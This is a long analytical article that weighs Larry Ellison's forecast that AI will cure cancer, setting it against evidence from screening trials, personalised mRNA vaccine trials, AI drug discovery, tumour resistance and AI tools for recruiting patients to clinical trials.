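Blood tests may prove more practical when given to people who already have a higher chance of cancer, because a larger share of the positive results will be right. On 4 November 2026, the British government announced a trial with tens of thousands of patients, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *'Multi-cancer' blood tests coming to some GP surgeries soon* (2026) reports that about 200 GP surgeries in England will offer tests for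 abdominal cancers that are hard to diagnose, including liver, ovarian and pancreatic cancer.

### AI reading of mammograms

The evidence is better for AI that helps doctors read scans. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI, as is normal in much of Europe. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones.

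Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. False alarms did not rise significantly, and the number of readings fell by 44%. That reduction matters because many countries are short of radiologists.

A higher detection rate could partly reflect overdiagnosis, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include tumours that radiologists missed and tumours that grew quickly after a clear result. In the final results, from January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% difference could have been due to chance, but the results were enough to establish that halving much of the reading work had not made screening worse. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%.

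These results support one of Ellison's five reasons, better diagnosis, but they are modest. AI improved an existing screening programme for one cancer, among women who already attended. The researchers did not measure deaths. Most of the cancers that kill people have no comparable routine scan for AI to read.

### From a tumour to a vaccine

Ellison describes a vaccine following soon after the blood test, but several slow steps come between them. A Galleri result takes about two weeks. Doctors then have to find the tumour. In PATHFINDER 2, a large North American study of the test, they took a median of 46 days to determine whether a positive result meant cancer.

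They also need a piece of the tumour, removed by a surgeon, because the blood of someone with an early cancer rarely contains enough tumour DNA to sequence properly. A 10-millilitre sample holds loose DNA equal to roughly 6,000 copies of the genome, nearly all of it from healthy cells. If one copy in 10,000 comes from the tumour, which is realistic for a small one, any particular mutation will appear in the sample 0.6 times on average. GRAIL gets round this by looking for a pattern across many sites in the DNA. The pattern can reveal that someone probably has cancer, but it does not identify the mutations a vaccine designer needs.

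Laboratory staff sequence DNA from the tumour and from the patient's normal cells, then compare the two to find the tumour's mutations. The sequencing machine may run for only a day or two, but transport, preparation and checking usually bring this stage to one or two weeks.

Software then chooses the targets. Cells chop up proteins and display the fragments on their surface, using molecules called HLA that vary from person to person. T cells, the immune cells that kill infected or abnormal cells, inspect these fragments. A mutation can produce a fragment, called a neoantigen, that appears on no healthy cell. The software predicts which neoantigens the patient's HLA molecules will display and which are likely to provoke T cells. The designers then write an mRNA sequence that instructs the patient's cells to make those fragments, which trains the immune system to attack cells that display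 them.

Ellison was right that AI is well suited to choosing the targets, but this step takes only hours or days and is already one of the quickest in the process. Moderna, the American company with the most advanced personalised cancer vaccine, has said it needs about six weeks to go from a tumour sample to a finished vaccine. If design takes two of those 42 days, doing it instantly would save less than 5% of the time. AI could help more by choosing better targets, because many predicted neoantigens provoke no immune response.

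The 48-hour target is most plausible for manufacturing. Technicians make a DNA template, use enzymes to copy it into mRNA, purify the product and enclose it in tiny droplets of fat that carry it into cells. The copying takes hours, and an automated line might conceivably complete all these steps in two days. One hospital programme is working in this direction. Its slides for the US National Academies describe AI-assisted design and small manufacturing units that could make mRNA vaccines at the patient's hospital.

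The maker then has to check that the vaccine is safe to inject. One set of tests covers many thousands of doses of an ordinary vaccine. A personalised vaccine is made in a separate batch for each patient, so the maker has to test each batch for identity, purity, strength and sterility. In the standard sterility test, staff keep samples in a nutrient broth for 14 days to see whether microbes grow, which is seven times as long as Ellison allowed for the whole process. Faster methods exist, but the maker has to convince regulators that they are as reliable. Manufacturing is the hard part of personalised vaccines, according to an article in Drug Discovery News.

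The table gives rough times for each step. They vary between hospitals and laboratories.

| Step | Typical time today |
|---|---|
| Result of the blood test | About 2 weeks |
| Scans and biopsy to confirm a cancer | About 6 weeks |
| Sequencing of tumour and normal DNA | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Choice of targets by software | Hours to days |
| Manufacture | Days to 2 weeks |
| Quality testing and release | About 2 weeks |
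| Proof of benefit in a phase 3 trial | About 3 years |

Patients would not each have to wait three years for proof, because regulators judge the method on a large group. Once they approve it, a company can use it to make new vaccines without a new trial for each. But any forecast has to include those three years. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first patients in 2017 and hopes to begin selling it in 2027. At the same speed, a vaccine that entered its first trial today would arrive at about the end of Ellison's ten years.

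### Replies to the 48-hour claim

The most direct reply was *Artificial intelligence and mRNA vaccines are not going to cure cancer*, by Vinay Prasad, an American oncologist who later ran the FDA centre that regulates vaccines. He was responding to a clip of Ellison at the White House. Prasad expected AI to have many uses in health care, such as making medical records easier to use and answering patients' questions. He was less enthusiastic about mRNA vaccines, which he said had unusual toxic effects.

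Prasad replied about a year and a half before the phase 3 results in melanoma, which weaken the general case against mRNA vaccines. Serious side effects were nearly as common among patients who received a placebo with the standard drug as among those who received the vaccine with it. The results do not show that Prasad was wrong about a cure.

Others objected more narrowly that Ellison had underestimated how complicated the immune system is. Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Claims about AI-driven mRNA vaccines stirs up controversy* records this among the harsh responses on social media, alongside much misinformation, including the claim that mRNA vaccines would cause a mass extinction. The objection holds up well. However quickly it is made, a vaccine with exactly the right sequence can still fail, because a tumour can suppress the T cells around it, stop displaying the fragments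 they recognise, or contain some cells that never had the mutation.

### The melanoma trials

The drug companies Moderna and Merck have tested their personalised cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, mainly in people who have had melanoma surgically removed. Many of these patients still have cancer cells, but too few to appear on a scan, and the vaccine is meant to help the immune system kill them. Patients also receive Merck's pembrolizumab (Keytruda), a standard drug that stops tumours from using a natural brake on T cells.

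In an earlier phase 2 trial with 157 patients, adding the vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 49%. In August 2026 the companies announced that a phase 3 trial had also succeeded. Reuters' *Moderna, Merck mRNA melanoma vaccine succeeds in first late-stage cancer trial* (2026) called it the first positive late-stage trial of an mRNA cancer vaccine. The full results followed in October, five days before Ellison spoke in Las Vegas.

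The trial included 1,137 patients with stage IIB to IV melanoma. Researchers randomly assigned two thirds of them to receive the vaccine and one third to receive a placebo, both with pembrolizumab. Each vaccine contained instructions for up to 34 neoantigens, and patients could have up to nine doses, three weeks apart. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) gives the main result as a hazard ratio of 0.58. This means that, at any given time, patients still free of cancer in the vaccine group had on average 58% of the risk of relapse or death faced by those in the placebo group.

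After two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of those who had pembrolizumab alone. Of every 100 patients who received the vaccine, about 12 avoided a relapse or death by then because of it, about 70 would have been well without it, and 18 relapsed or died despite it. The risk of metastasis or death was 38% lower in the vaccine group.

The benefit appeared only after the first six months, during which the two groups did equally badly, with a hazard ratio of 0.99. After that, when patients had finished their course of the vaccine, the ratio was 0.42. This suggests that the T cells needed months to build up. If so, a vaccine ready in 48 hours would still not protect anyone for some time. Faster manufacturing could help patients who relapse early, though. Treatment in the trial began 13 weeks after surgery, according to KSL's *Merck/Moderna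 cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*, a Reuters story. When the researchers left out patients who never had a dose of vaccine or placebo, the overall reduction in risk rose from 42% to 49%.

The companies reported a favourable trend in survival, but too few patients had died to establish whether the vaccine helps people live longer. The companies are preparing to apply for approval in the United States.

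Ellison's forecast depends largely on how well the method works in other cancers. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, thinks the vaccine should add some benefit wherever Keytruda works, and American regulators have approved Keytruda for 19 types of cancer. Financial analysts were more doubtful. One at RBC Capital Markets told Reuters that melanoma "was supposed to be the best case". Sunlight leaves melanomas with far more mutations than most tumours have, which gives the vaccine more targets. RBC also said that giving immunotherapy before surgery might work about as well at a lower cost.

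Scientific American counts at least 50 active trials of personalised mRNA vaccines across more than 20 types of cancer. Merck and Moderna have nine phase 2 and 3 trials under way, including three phase 3 trials in lung cancer. In the trials Scientific American describes, patients receive the vaccine after surgery and alongside standard drugs. Even if every trial succeeded, the vaccines would mainly prevent relapses in people whose tumours a surgeon could remove. Showing that they work in patients who already have metastatic disease would require separate evidence.

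### A small trial in pancreatic cancer

Pancreatic cancer is a harder test because it has few mutations and responds poorly to immunotherapy. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York gave 16 patients a personalised mRNA vaccine from the German company BioNTech after surgery, along with chemotherapy and an immunotherapy drug. The vaccine produced T cells against the tumour's neoantigens in eight of the 16.

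After a median follow-up of 3.2 years, the median time to recurrence or death was 13.4 months among patients without a response. Among patients with a response, more than half were still free of cancer, so the researchers could not yet calculate a median. Many of the T cells produced by the vaccine were also still present years later, which is encouraging because this cancer usually comes back quickly.

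But this phase 1 trial had no control group, and it compared patients who responded to the vaccine with patients who did not. People with stronger immune systems may be more likely to respond to a vaccine and also more likely to stay well without one. Only a randomised trial can separate that explanation from an effect of the vaccine itself. BioNTech and its partner Genentech began one in 2023 and planned to enrol about 260 patients. All of them must have a tumour that surgeons can remove, which rules out roughly four in five people with pancreatic cancer at diagnosis.

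## Discovering cancer drugs with AI

Patients whose tumours surgeons cannot remove depend mainly on drugs, and Ellison gave faster drug discovery as one reason for his forecast. Daraxonrasib, a pill for advanced pancreatic cancer that has progressed despite earlier treatment, is an example of what drug discovery can achieve. In a 500-patient trial presented in May 2026, it nearly doubled median survival, and oncologists at the presentation gave a 42-second standing ovation, according to Walsh (2026), in *The most hopeful cancer news in years*. The FDA approved it on 26 August, about four years after the first patient took it. But daraxonrasib extends life, and nothing so far suggests that it cures metastatic disease. Ellison's forecast would require more effective drugs than this one for many cancers.

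### From a target to a candidate drug

Discovery starts with a target, usually a protein that the tumour needs in order to grow. Software can look for proteins that matter more to cancer cells than to healthy ones by searching gene sequences, published papers and the results of experiments in which researchers switched off one gene at a time. Researchers still have to block each candidate protein in living cells and see whether the cells die, because a tumour can make a lot of a protein without depending on it.

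Finding a drug can be harder than finding its target. Scientists linked mutated RAS genes to human cancer in 1982, and more than 90% of pancreatic tumours carry a mutation in one of them. But the RAS protein has few pockets where a drug could lodge, and chemists failed for nearly forty years to block it. Daraxonrasib gets round this problem by attaching to a second protein in the cell, and the pair then binds to RAS. AI might shorten the search for molecules like this.

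Most cancer drugs are either small molecules, which patients can often swallow, or proteins such as antibodies, which doctors inject. Programs trained on known examples of either kind can propose new ones that ought to fit the target. The company Insilico Medicine used one AI program to choose a target for a lung disease and another to generate a molecule against it. The work took 18 months, compared with the several years drug companies commonly need, and cost about $2.6 million, according to *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*. Chemists still have to make the molecules that programs propose, and some promising designs are too unstable or too difficult to produce.

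The next task is to predict how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, and whether it will also bind to proteins it shouldn't. This is difficult because proteins move. FGFR2, a protein that drives some bile duct cancers, closely resembles FGFR1 and FGFR4, which healthy tissues need. Older drugs block several of these proteins, which raises patients' blood phosphate.

The American company Relay Therapeutics looked for a difference in how the proteins move, using molecular dynamics simulations, which calculate how each atom in a protein shifts over time. The drug it designed, lirafugratinib, binds to FGFR1 and FGFR2 in the same way. According to *Signaling Pathway and Small-Molecule Drug Discovery of FGFR*, a flexible loop seen in the simulations may explain why the drug blocks FGFR2 so much better than FGFR1. *Clinical Developments and Challenges in Treating FGFR2-Driven Gastric Cancer*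 reports that its selectivity for FGFR2 is more than 250-fold over FGFR1 and more than 5,000-fold over FGFR4. In preclinical tests, the drug also raised phosphate much less than older drugs did.

Toxicity is harder to predict than binding, which involves two molecules. Harm can come from the drug acting on any of thousands of other proteins, from whatever the liver turns the drug into, or from the drug's intended effect on a healthy organ. There is also less data for training software to predict toxicity, because companies publish little about the molecules they abandon.

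Candidates that get through all this are tested in cells and then in animals. For *Understanding and Overcoming Resistance to Selective FGFR inhibitors Across FGFR2-Driven Malignancies*, researchers implanted fragments of patients' tumours in mice, treated groups of eight for up to 50 days and measured the tumours twice a week. Better software could have helped them choose which drug to try first, but the tumours would have taken just as long to shrink or grow. The mice also had almost no immune system, which allows human tissue to survive in them but makes them a poor guide to any drug that works through a patient's immune cells.

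Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) cites this dependence on the laboratory as the reason AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics. Axios also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had shown for the first time that it could do the kind of lab work that would give AI a larger role in experiments. Better planning means fewer experiments, which could save a lot of time even if each one takes as long as before.

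### OpenAI's protein designs

The most striking recent evidence on the design step is a paper OpenAI published on 24 November 2026, four weeks after Ellison's talk. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests of proteins that OpenAI's general-purpose models helped design. Until then, biologists had mostly relied on specialised programs for this work.

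In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and had to design small proteins that would stick to them. For a target called IL-7Rα, it proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and building blocks that would support them. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences (the order of the building blocks in each protein) and picked which candidates to make. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI Designs Proteins with GPT-6* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the results for each target.

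| Target | Role in the body | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | Inflammation, for instance in psoriasis | 18 |
| VEGF-A | Growth of blood vessels, including those that feed tumours | 8 |
| PD-L1 | A brake on T cells that many tumours exploit | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | Survival of immune cells | 3 |
| TrkA | Nerve growth and pain | 1 |
| All five | | 35 of 322 |

A hit rate of one in nine is useful because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs in a few weeks and needs only a handful of good ones to continue. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Protein Design Preprint* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, notes that the paper introducing RFdiffusion, a specialised program, reported a higher rate of 19%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used partly different targets.

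The second experiment was easier because the models started from proteins that already bound their targets. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are very small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. They also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used or developed as medicines, and 179 of the 272 new versions (66%) still bound the target.

OpenAI also ran computer-only tests. In one, which involved predicting how small molecules sit in a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialised program DiffDock-L scored 50%. According to oaoage, some of these scores may reflect answers the models had memorised, and the models are still weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence. OpenAI had cautioned in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value because it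 is unclear whether a better score means a more useful protein. The laboratory results therefore deserve most of the weight.

Onava's results show progress in designing proteins that bind to a target, a step that was seldom the obstacle to new cancer drugs. Two of the five targets, VEGF-A and PD-L1, are among the best known in oncology, and doctors have had antibodies against both for years. To work as a drug, a protein that binds to PD-L1 would also have to avoid binding to similar proteins, stay intact in the blood, stop PD-L1 from suppressing T cells and do no serious harm, and Onava's binding tests covered none of that. The advance is that a general model can design such binding proteins at all. If protein design improves whenever the general models do, it could improve quickly. The score for ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability rose from 0.41 with GPT-5.6 to 0.57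 with GPT-6.2.

### Results in patients

Lirafugratinib is the cancer drug that has gone furthest with this kind of computational help. The FDA (2026) approved it on 23 September for adults with advanced bile duct cancer who have already had treatment and whose tumours have a fused or otherwise rearranged FGFR2 gene.

In lirafugratinib's trial, 46% of patients had a confirmed response, according to The Biotech Times' *Elevar Therapeutics wins FDA approval for Lyrfigtu in bile duct cancer* (2026). A response normally means that the tumours shrank by at least 30% in diameter. Pemigatinib, an older drug against the same target, had a response rate of 35.5%. Every patient in the lirafugratinib trial took the drug, according to OncLive's *FDA Approves Lirafugratinib for Pretreated, Locally Advanced or Metastatic Cholangiocarcinoma* (2026). There was therefore no comparison group, and some of the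 difference between the two rates may come from the patients rather than the drug.

The drug will also help few people. Only about 9% of patients with bile duct cancer have an altered FGFR2 gene of any kind, according to *Treatment of biliary tract cancer*. About 8,000 Americans a year develop the disease, so at most about 700 of them could benefit, or one in 3,000 new US cancer patients.

Outside cancer, two drugs have produced stronger evidence for AI's role in discovery. One is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda that two American companies, Nimbus and Schrödinger, first designed using computation. In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for deucravacitinib, an existing pill with the same target (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*). This large difference suggests that computation can find a much better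 molecule for a known target. The result may not carry over to cancer, however, because tumours, unlike inflamed skin, evolve to escape drugs.

The other is Insilico's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule. In a phase 2 trial, 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by about 20 millilitres on placebo. Only 18 patients took that dose, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. China cleared a trial of an inhaled version in April 2026, as *Insilico Medicine Secures Chinese Clinical Clearance for AI-Discovered Rentosertib Inhalation* reports.

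As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). IntuitionLabs sells AI services to drug companies, so it has little reason to play down the success of AI-discovered drugs. Neither of the two leading candidates, zasocitinib and rentosertib, has been approved since. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), and rentosertib still has to succeed in phase 3.

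Whether an AI-designed cancer drug has already been approved depends on what counts as AI. Relay designed lirafugratinib largely with physics simulations, not with a program that learns from data. But physics-based calculation also played a large part in zasocitinib, which people routinely call an AI drug. Anyone who counts zasocitinib should probably count lirafugratinib too, and by that definition the first approval has already happened.

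The same vagueness means there is no agreed count of AI-designed cancer drugs by trial phase. Companies apply the label to molecules that software generated from scratch, molecules it helped chemists improve, and old drugs it matched with new diseases. Most AI-designed cancer drugs are in phase 1 or 2. One of the very few to go further is zovegalisib, another Relay drug, which entered a phase 3 trial in breast cancer in 2025. Companies have abandoned others, including EXS-21546, which the British company Exscientia dropped in 2023 after concluding that it would struggle to find a dose both effective and safe.

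The best-known comparison of success rates, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), covers molecules from companies built around AI. In phase 1, 21 of 24 molecules (88%) succeeded, compared with historical averages of 40% to 65%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is close to the usual rate.

These samples are too small to show much. With four successes in ten, the true phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74% (the 95% confidence interval), so AI molecules could be much better or much worse than ordinary ones. The phase 1 interval of 68% to 97% does suggest a real advantage. Part of that advantage may come from the choice of molecules, since the sample included existing drugs with new uses, and doctors already knew something about their safety. Many AI companies also begin with well-studied targets.

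If the pattern is real, it makes sense, because chemistry software is good at predicting properties that matter in phase 1, such as how a molecule dissolves, but success in phase 2 depends on the biology of the disease. The comparison covered all diseases together, and cancer drugs fail more often than most.

### Why tumours outlast good drugs

The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 drugs approved up to 9 October. Ten of them treat cancer, not counting imaging agents and a drug for polycythaemia vera, a slow-growing blood cancer. Eight of the ten are for patients who have already had other treatment, which has usually stopped working. Two, camizestrant and vepdegestrant, are for breast cancers with a mutation in ESR1, the gene for the oestrogen receptor. That mutation often emerges during hormone treatment and lets the tumour grow despite it. Much of the pharmaceutical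 industry's effort therefore goes into replacing its own earlier drugs.

A tumour usually has resistant cells before treatment begins. In 2017 researchers in the British TRACERx project sequenced several parts of each of 100 early lung cancers. In the typical tumour, about 30% of the mutations appeared in only some of the cancer cells. A drug aimed at one of those mutations kills only the cells that have it. Doctors who biopsy a single spot can wrongly conclude that every cancer cell has the mutation.

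Drugs aimed at a mutation in every tumour cell do better, but they can still leave resistant cells behind. If a tumour has N cells and a fraction u happen to carry a change that protects against the drug, Nu cells will survive. In a tumour of one billion cells, where one in ten million is resistant, the drug kills 99.99999% of the cells and leaves 100, any of which can regrow the tumour.

In patients with bile duct cancer and FGFR2 fusions, pemigatinib kept the disease from progressing for a median of 6.9 months. *Advances in FGF/FGFR Signaling* describes how tumours become resistant to such drugs. In some, a new mutation changes the shape of FGFR2 so that the drug no longer fits, or locks the protein in its active state. In others, the cells turn on different proteins, such as EGFR or MET, which send the same growth signal by another route. Some cells also change type and become more mobile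 and less sensitive to treatment.

In preclinical tests, lirafugratinib still works against several of the FGFR2 mutations that make tumours resistant to older drugs. It cannot help much when growth signals bypass FGFR2. Some tumours resist from the start, which *FGF family in health and disease* links to damage in TP53, a gene that normally stops faulty cells from dividing and one of the most commonly mutated genes in cancer. Response rates also vary by organ. Among 22 patients with FGFR2-altered stomach cancer, 18% responded to lirafugratinib, well under half the rate in bile duct cancer.

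Harm to healthy tissue also limits what cancer drugs can do. Cancer cells grow from the patient's own cells and use mostly the same proteins, so a dose high enough to kill every tumour cell may also kill the patient. Mutated proteins make the best targets because healthy cells lack them, but many tumours depend on normal proteins in abnormal amounts. A more selective molecule does not solve that problem, because it will bind the same protein in the gut or bone marrow just as well.

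Combining drugs is the standard response to resistance. If surviving a second drug takes an unrelated protective change, also present in one cell in ten million, only cells with both changes survive both drugs. In a tumour of N cells, where a fraction u carry each change, k such drugs would leave an expected Nuᵏ survivors. For a billion cells, adding the second drug cuts that number from 100 to 0.00001, so only about one such tumour in 100,000 would contain a survivor. Doctors cure most childhood leukaemia with drug combinations and control HIV in much the same way.

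The calculation fails in most solid tumours for two reasons. First, a single change can protect a cell against both drugs. If that change occurs in one cell in a billion, the tumour in the example will on average contain one such cell. Second, side effects add up, so patients often cannot take full doses of all the drugs at once, and more cells survive each drug at half doses.

### What more capable AI might find

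The optimistic case looks strongest for drug combinations. Doctors could make 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three from 300 drugs, before choosing doses or the order of treatment. Researchers can try only a tiny share of these in patients, and they tend to pick drugs that are already popular. They also tend to pick popular targets. Approved drugs act on fewer than 1,000 of the roughly 20,000 proteins that human genes encode, and some of the others are probably weak points in cancers that nobody has examined closely.

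People have found valuable drug combinations without AI designing them. *November FDA Approvals Bring New Options Across 5 Cancers* (McCormick, 2026) describes one for patients whose bladder cancer has grown into the muscle and who cannot or will not take the chemotherapy drug cisplatin. It pairs durvalumab, an antibody against PD-L1, with enfortumab vedotin, an antibody that carries a poison into the tumour. Given before and after surgery, the pair raised two-year survival from 69.4% to 78.4%. The FDA also approved an injectable form of amivantamab in November. This single antibody blocks both EGFR and MET, which tumours can use to resist other drugs. It shrank tumours in 42% of patients whose head and neck cancers had come back or spread after chemotherapy and immunotherapy. If people can get such results by testing a few plausible pairs, a system that could predict the best of several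 million might do much better.

There is early evidence that AI can make this kind of prediction. In October 2025, researchers at Google and Yale used an AI model to search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model picked silmitasertib, which scientists had not previously linked to that effect. Laboratory tests in cells, rather than patients, confirmed the prediction. The drug and the immune signal together increased the display of protein fragments to T cells by about 50%.

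Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the broadest version of the argument. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he reasoned that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, that talented researchers could have made many of them years earlier, and that millions of AI researchers would therefore speed up the whole field. Daraxonrasib fits this argument quite well, because RAS was the most obvious target in cancer for decades and blocking it in pancreatic cancer took a clever idea more than a new instrument. According to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* (2026), drugmakers and scientists are not convinced that AI is anywhere close to delivering what Amodei promises.

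Someone who thinks highly of AI could still share their doubts. To predict which three drugs will hold back a tumour for years, a model needs records of how tumours changed under treatment, ideally from repeated biopsies, and hospitals seldom collect them. A more intelligent model can learn more from the existing data and suggest which experiments to run next, but somebody still has to run them. The Cancer Letter's guest editorial *The defining question of the next decade* (2026) argues that the important question is now who decides which drug candidates move forward, and why, rather than how many the industry can generate. Having many more AI-designed candidates would make that choice harder unless AI also became good at predicting which of them will help patients.

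Ellison's forecast gives two dates, October 2031 and October 2036, and the later one leaves much more time for AI to discover new drugs. Daraxonrasib went from its first patient to approval in about four years, which is fast. At that pace, a drug would have to enter its first trial by October 2027 to reach patients by October 2031, so nearly all the drugs needed to meet the earlier date would have to exist already, at least as laboratory candidates. For the later date, the cutoff is October 2032, which gives much more capable AI six years to find targets and combinations that people have missed.

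## Clinical trials and Ellison's plan to widen them

Every new drug has to go through trials in people. Or-El reported that Ellison wants Oracle Health's software to open these trials to a larger and more varied group of patients than the big research hospitals reach. The plan matters to his timetable because Nagraj links the "five to 10 years" directly to AI boosting clinical trials.

Ellison is right that many patients have no access to a trial. But wider access may not bring cures much sooner, because recruitment is only part of the time a trial takes.

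### Who takes part in cancer trials

About 7% of American cancer patients join a treatment trial, according to a 2024 estimate by Joseph Unger and colleagues based on hospital records from 2013 to 2017. The share was about 22% at comprehensive cancer centres designated by the National Cancer Institute, which are mostly large research hospitals, and about 4% in community cancer programmes.

An earlier analysis by Unger's group looked at why patients did not join. It pooled 13 studies covering nearly 9,000 patients.

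| What happened | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| The hospital had no suitable trial | 55.6% |
| A trial existed, but the patient was ineligible | 21.5% |
| The patient was eligible but did not join | 14.8% |
| The patient joined | 8.1% |

These figures support Ellison's argument. Of the 44.4% of patients whose hospital had a suitable trial, 18% joined it (8.1 ÷ 44.4). If every hospital had a suitable trial and patients joined at the same rate, participation would more than double, from 8.1% to 18%.

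Trial participants also differ from cancer patients in general. Researchers who reviewed the trials behind FDA cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2018 found that about 3% of participants were Black, about a fifth of the share expected from US cancer rates. Such gaps can mislead doctors because tumours differ between populations. About half of East Asian patients with lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, have a mutation in the EGFR gene, compared with about 15% of white patients. A trial in only one of these groups would give a wrong estimate of how many people worldwide an EGFR drug could help. More varied enrolment would correct that, but it would not make the trial finish sooner.

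### Matching patients to trials with AI

A cancer trial may have dozens of entry conditions, covering the tumour's stage and mutations, earlier treatments, kidney function and other illnesses. Much of the information needed to check them is in doctors' free-text notes. Research nurses often have to read charts one at a time to find it, but language models can do much of that reading.

In 2024, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested a system called TrialGPT on short patient summaries. It correctly judged whether patients met individual trial entry conditions 87% of the time, close to experts' accuracy. In a small test with clinicians, it cut screening time by about 43%. But real charts are longer and messier than the summaries, and faster screening does not guarantee more patients will enrol.

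Better evidence comes from a randomised trial published in 2025 by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Staff recruiting for a heart failure study screened about 4,500 possible participants, half with the help of a language model and half by hand. They enrolled 35 people from the AI group and 19 from the other. The relative gain was large, but fewer than 2% of the AI group enrolled.

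Results in cancer are mixed. In a non-randomised comparison at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, also in Boston, patients whom doctors found through the matching software MatchMiner agreed to join trials 55 days sooner than other participants. In a later randomised trial there, AI identified patients whose cancer was growing, and their oncologists received notices about trials that fitted the tumour's mutations, but the notices did not increase enrolment. A patient may be too ill to join by the time a notice arrives or may live too far away, and the oncologist may prefer another treatment.

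AI may help more by changing the entry conditions. In 2021, researchers at Stanford University and the drug company Genentech used the records of people with advanced lung cancer to simulate completed trials under different entry rules. They found that many common exclusions, such as those based on certain laboratory results, had little effect on the drugs' estimated benefit. Dropping those exclusions roughly doubled the number of eligible patients. Changing the conditions could help some of the 21.5% whom trials now turn away, which better matching could not do.

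### Oracle's trial software

Oracle does not yet offer what Ellison described. A week before his talk, it announced its closest project, a non-binding agreement with the drug company AstraZeneca to "explore" how AI and patient data could help doctors find people for trials. Stan (2026) reports in *AstraZeneca and Oracle team up on AI to find patients* that the first programme, in Abu Dhabi, is for uncontrolled high blood pressure. Later projects in the United States, the Middle East and Europe include work on cancer. AstraZeneca will not see who the patients are, and each project needs legal, privacy and ethics checks before it starts.

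Oracle's plan for smaller hospitals is to build its trial software into its new electronic health record in 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle ramps up agentic AI for healthcare, unveils new features for patients*. Software that listens to doctors' conversations with patients and takes notes could then supply trial data, so staff would not have to type the same information into a second system. Oracle also presents trials as a new source of income for community and rural hospitals. This income could matter as much as the software, since a small hospital needs money for research nurses before it can open a trial.

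This description covers only hospitals that use Oracle's record system, but Ellison's broader promise also depends on hospitals that use Epic and other competitors. In November 2025, Oracle (2025) announced a collaboration with the Cancer Center Informatics Society, whose network includes leading research centres and community cancer centres. The collaboration's aims include trials and the exchange of records between different systems. Smith reports that Oracle's patient portal, due to reach its first users in November 2026, should also work across rival record systems, starting in the United States.

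A hospital needs more than access to a patient's record to give an experimental cancer drug. It needs a pharmacy that can prepare the drug, staff who can handle unexpected side effects, and scanners available on fixed dates. Phase 1 patients may need blood tests every few hours on some days. Some steps, such as routine blood tests or the delivery of tablets, can move closer to home, but a patient in a small town may still have to travel for the rest.

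### The African network

The African trial network that Ellison mentioned is almost certainly the Africa Clinical Research Network (ACRN). Oracle supplies its software, and its first two backers were the Gates Foundation and Ellison's institute in Oxford. According to *Why Africa Could Be The Next Frontier For Clinical Trials* (Schell, 2026), ACRN's founder and chief executive, Tariro Makadzange, wants to raise Africa's share of the world's clinical trials from about 3% to 15% within a decade. Africa has about 20% of the world's people.

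ACRN is still young. It received nearly 600 applications from hospitals and researchers, visited more than 80 sites in 15 countries, and had chosen 35 by March 2026. About two thirds of those were highly experienced in research, and the rest were newer to it but could reach many patients. Oracle (2026) reports that the network had 59 sites in 14 countries by May.

The network's first trial with Oracle studies pre-eclampsia rather than cancer. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, and researchers want to know whether quick tests of substances from the placenta can predict its severe complications. The trial began in February 2026 in Zimbabwe, Rwanda and Tanzania and aims to recruit 1,106 pregnant women. ACRN plans more trials in global health this year and is talking to drug companies about other fields. Schell notes that most company-sponsored trials in Africa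 have been late-phase studies of vaccines or HIV, and that cancer is underrepresented.

The network addresses a real inequality, and some of its work could transfer to cancer. It is standardising contracts and start-up procedures across its sites so that companies do not have to negotiate each contract from scratch. But about half of the sites that applied kept their records on paper. Software cannot search paper records for suitable patients, so those sites would have to install electronic systems before they could use Ellison's method. Even if Makadzange reaches her 15% target on time, she will do so in about 2036, and cancer trials that begin then will report after Ellison's deadline.

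### From the first dose to approval

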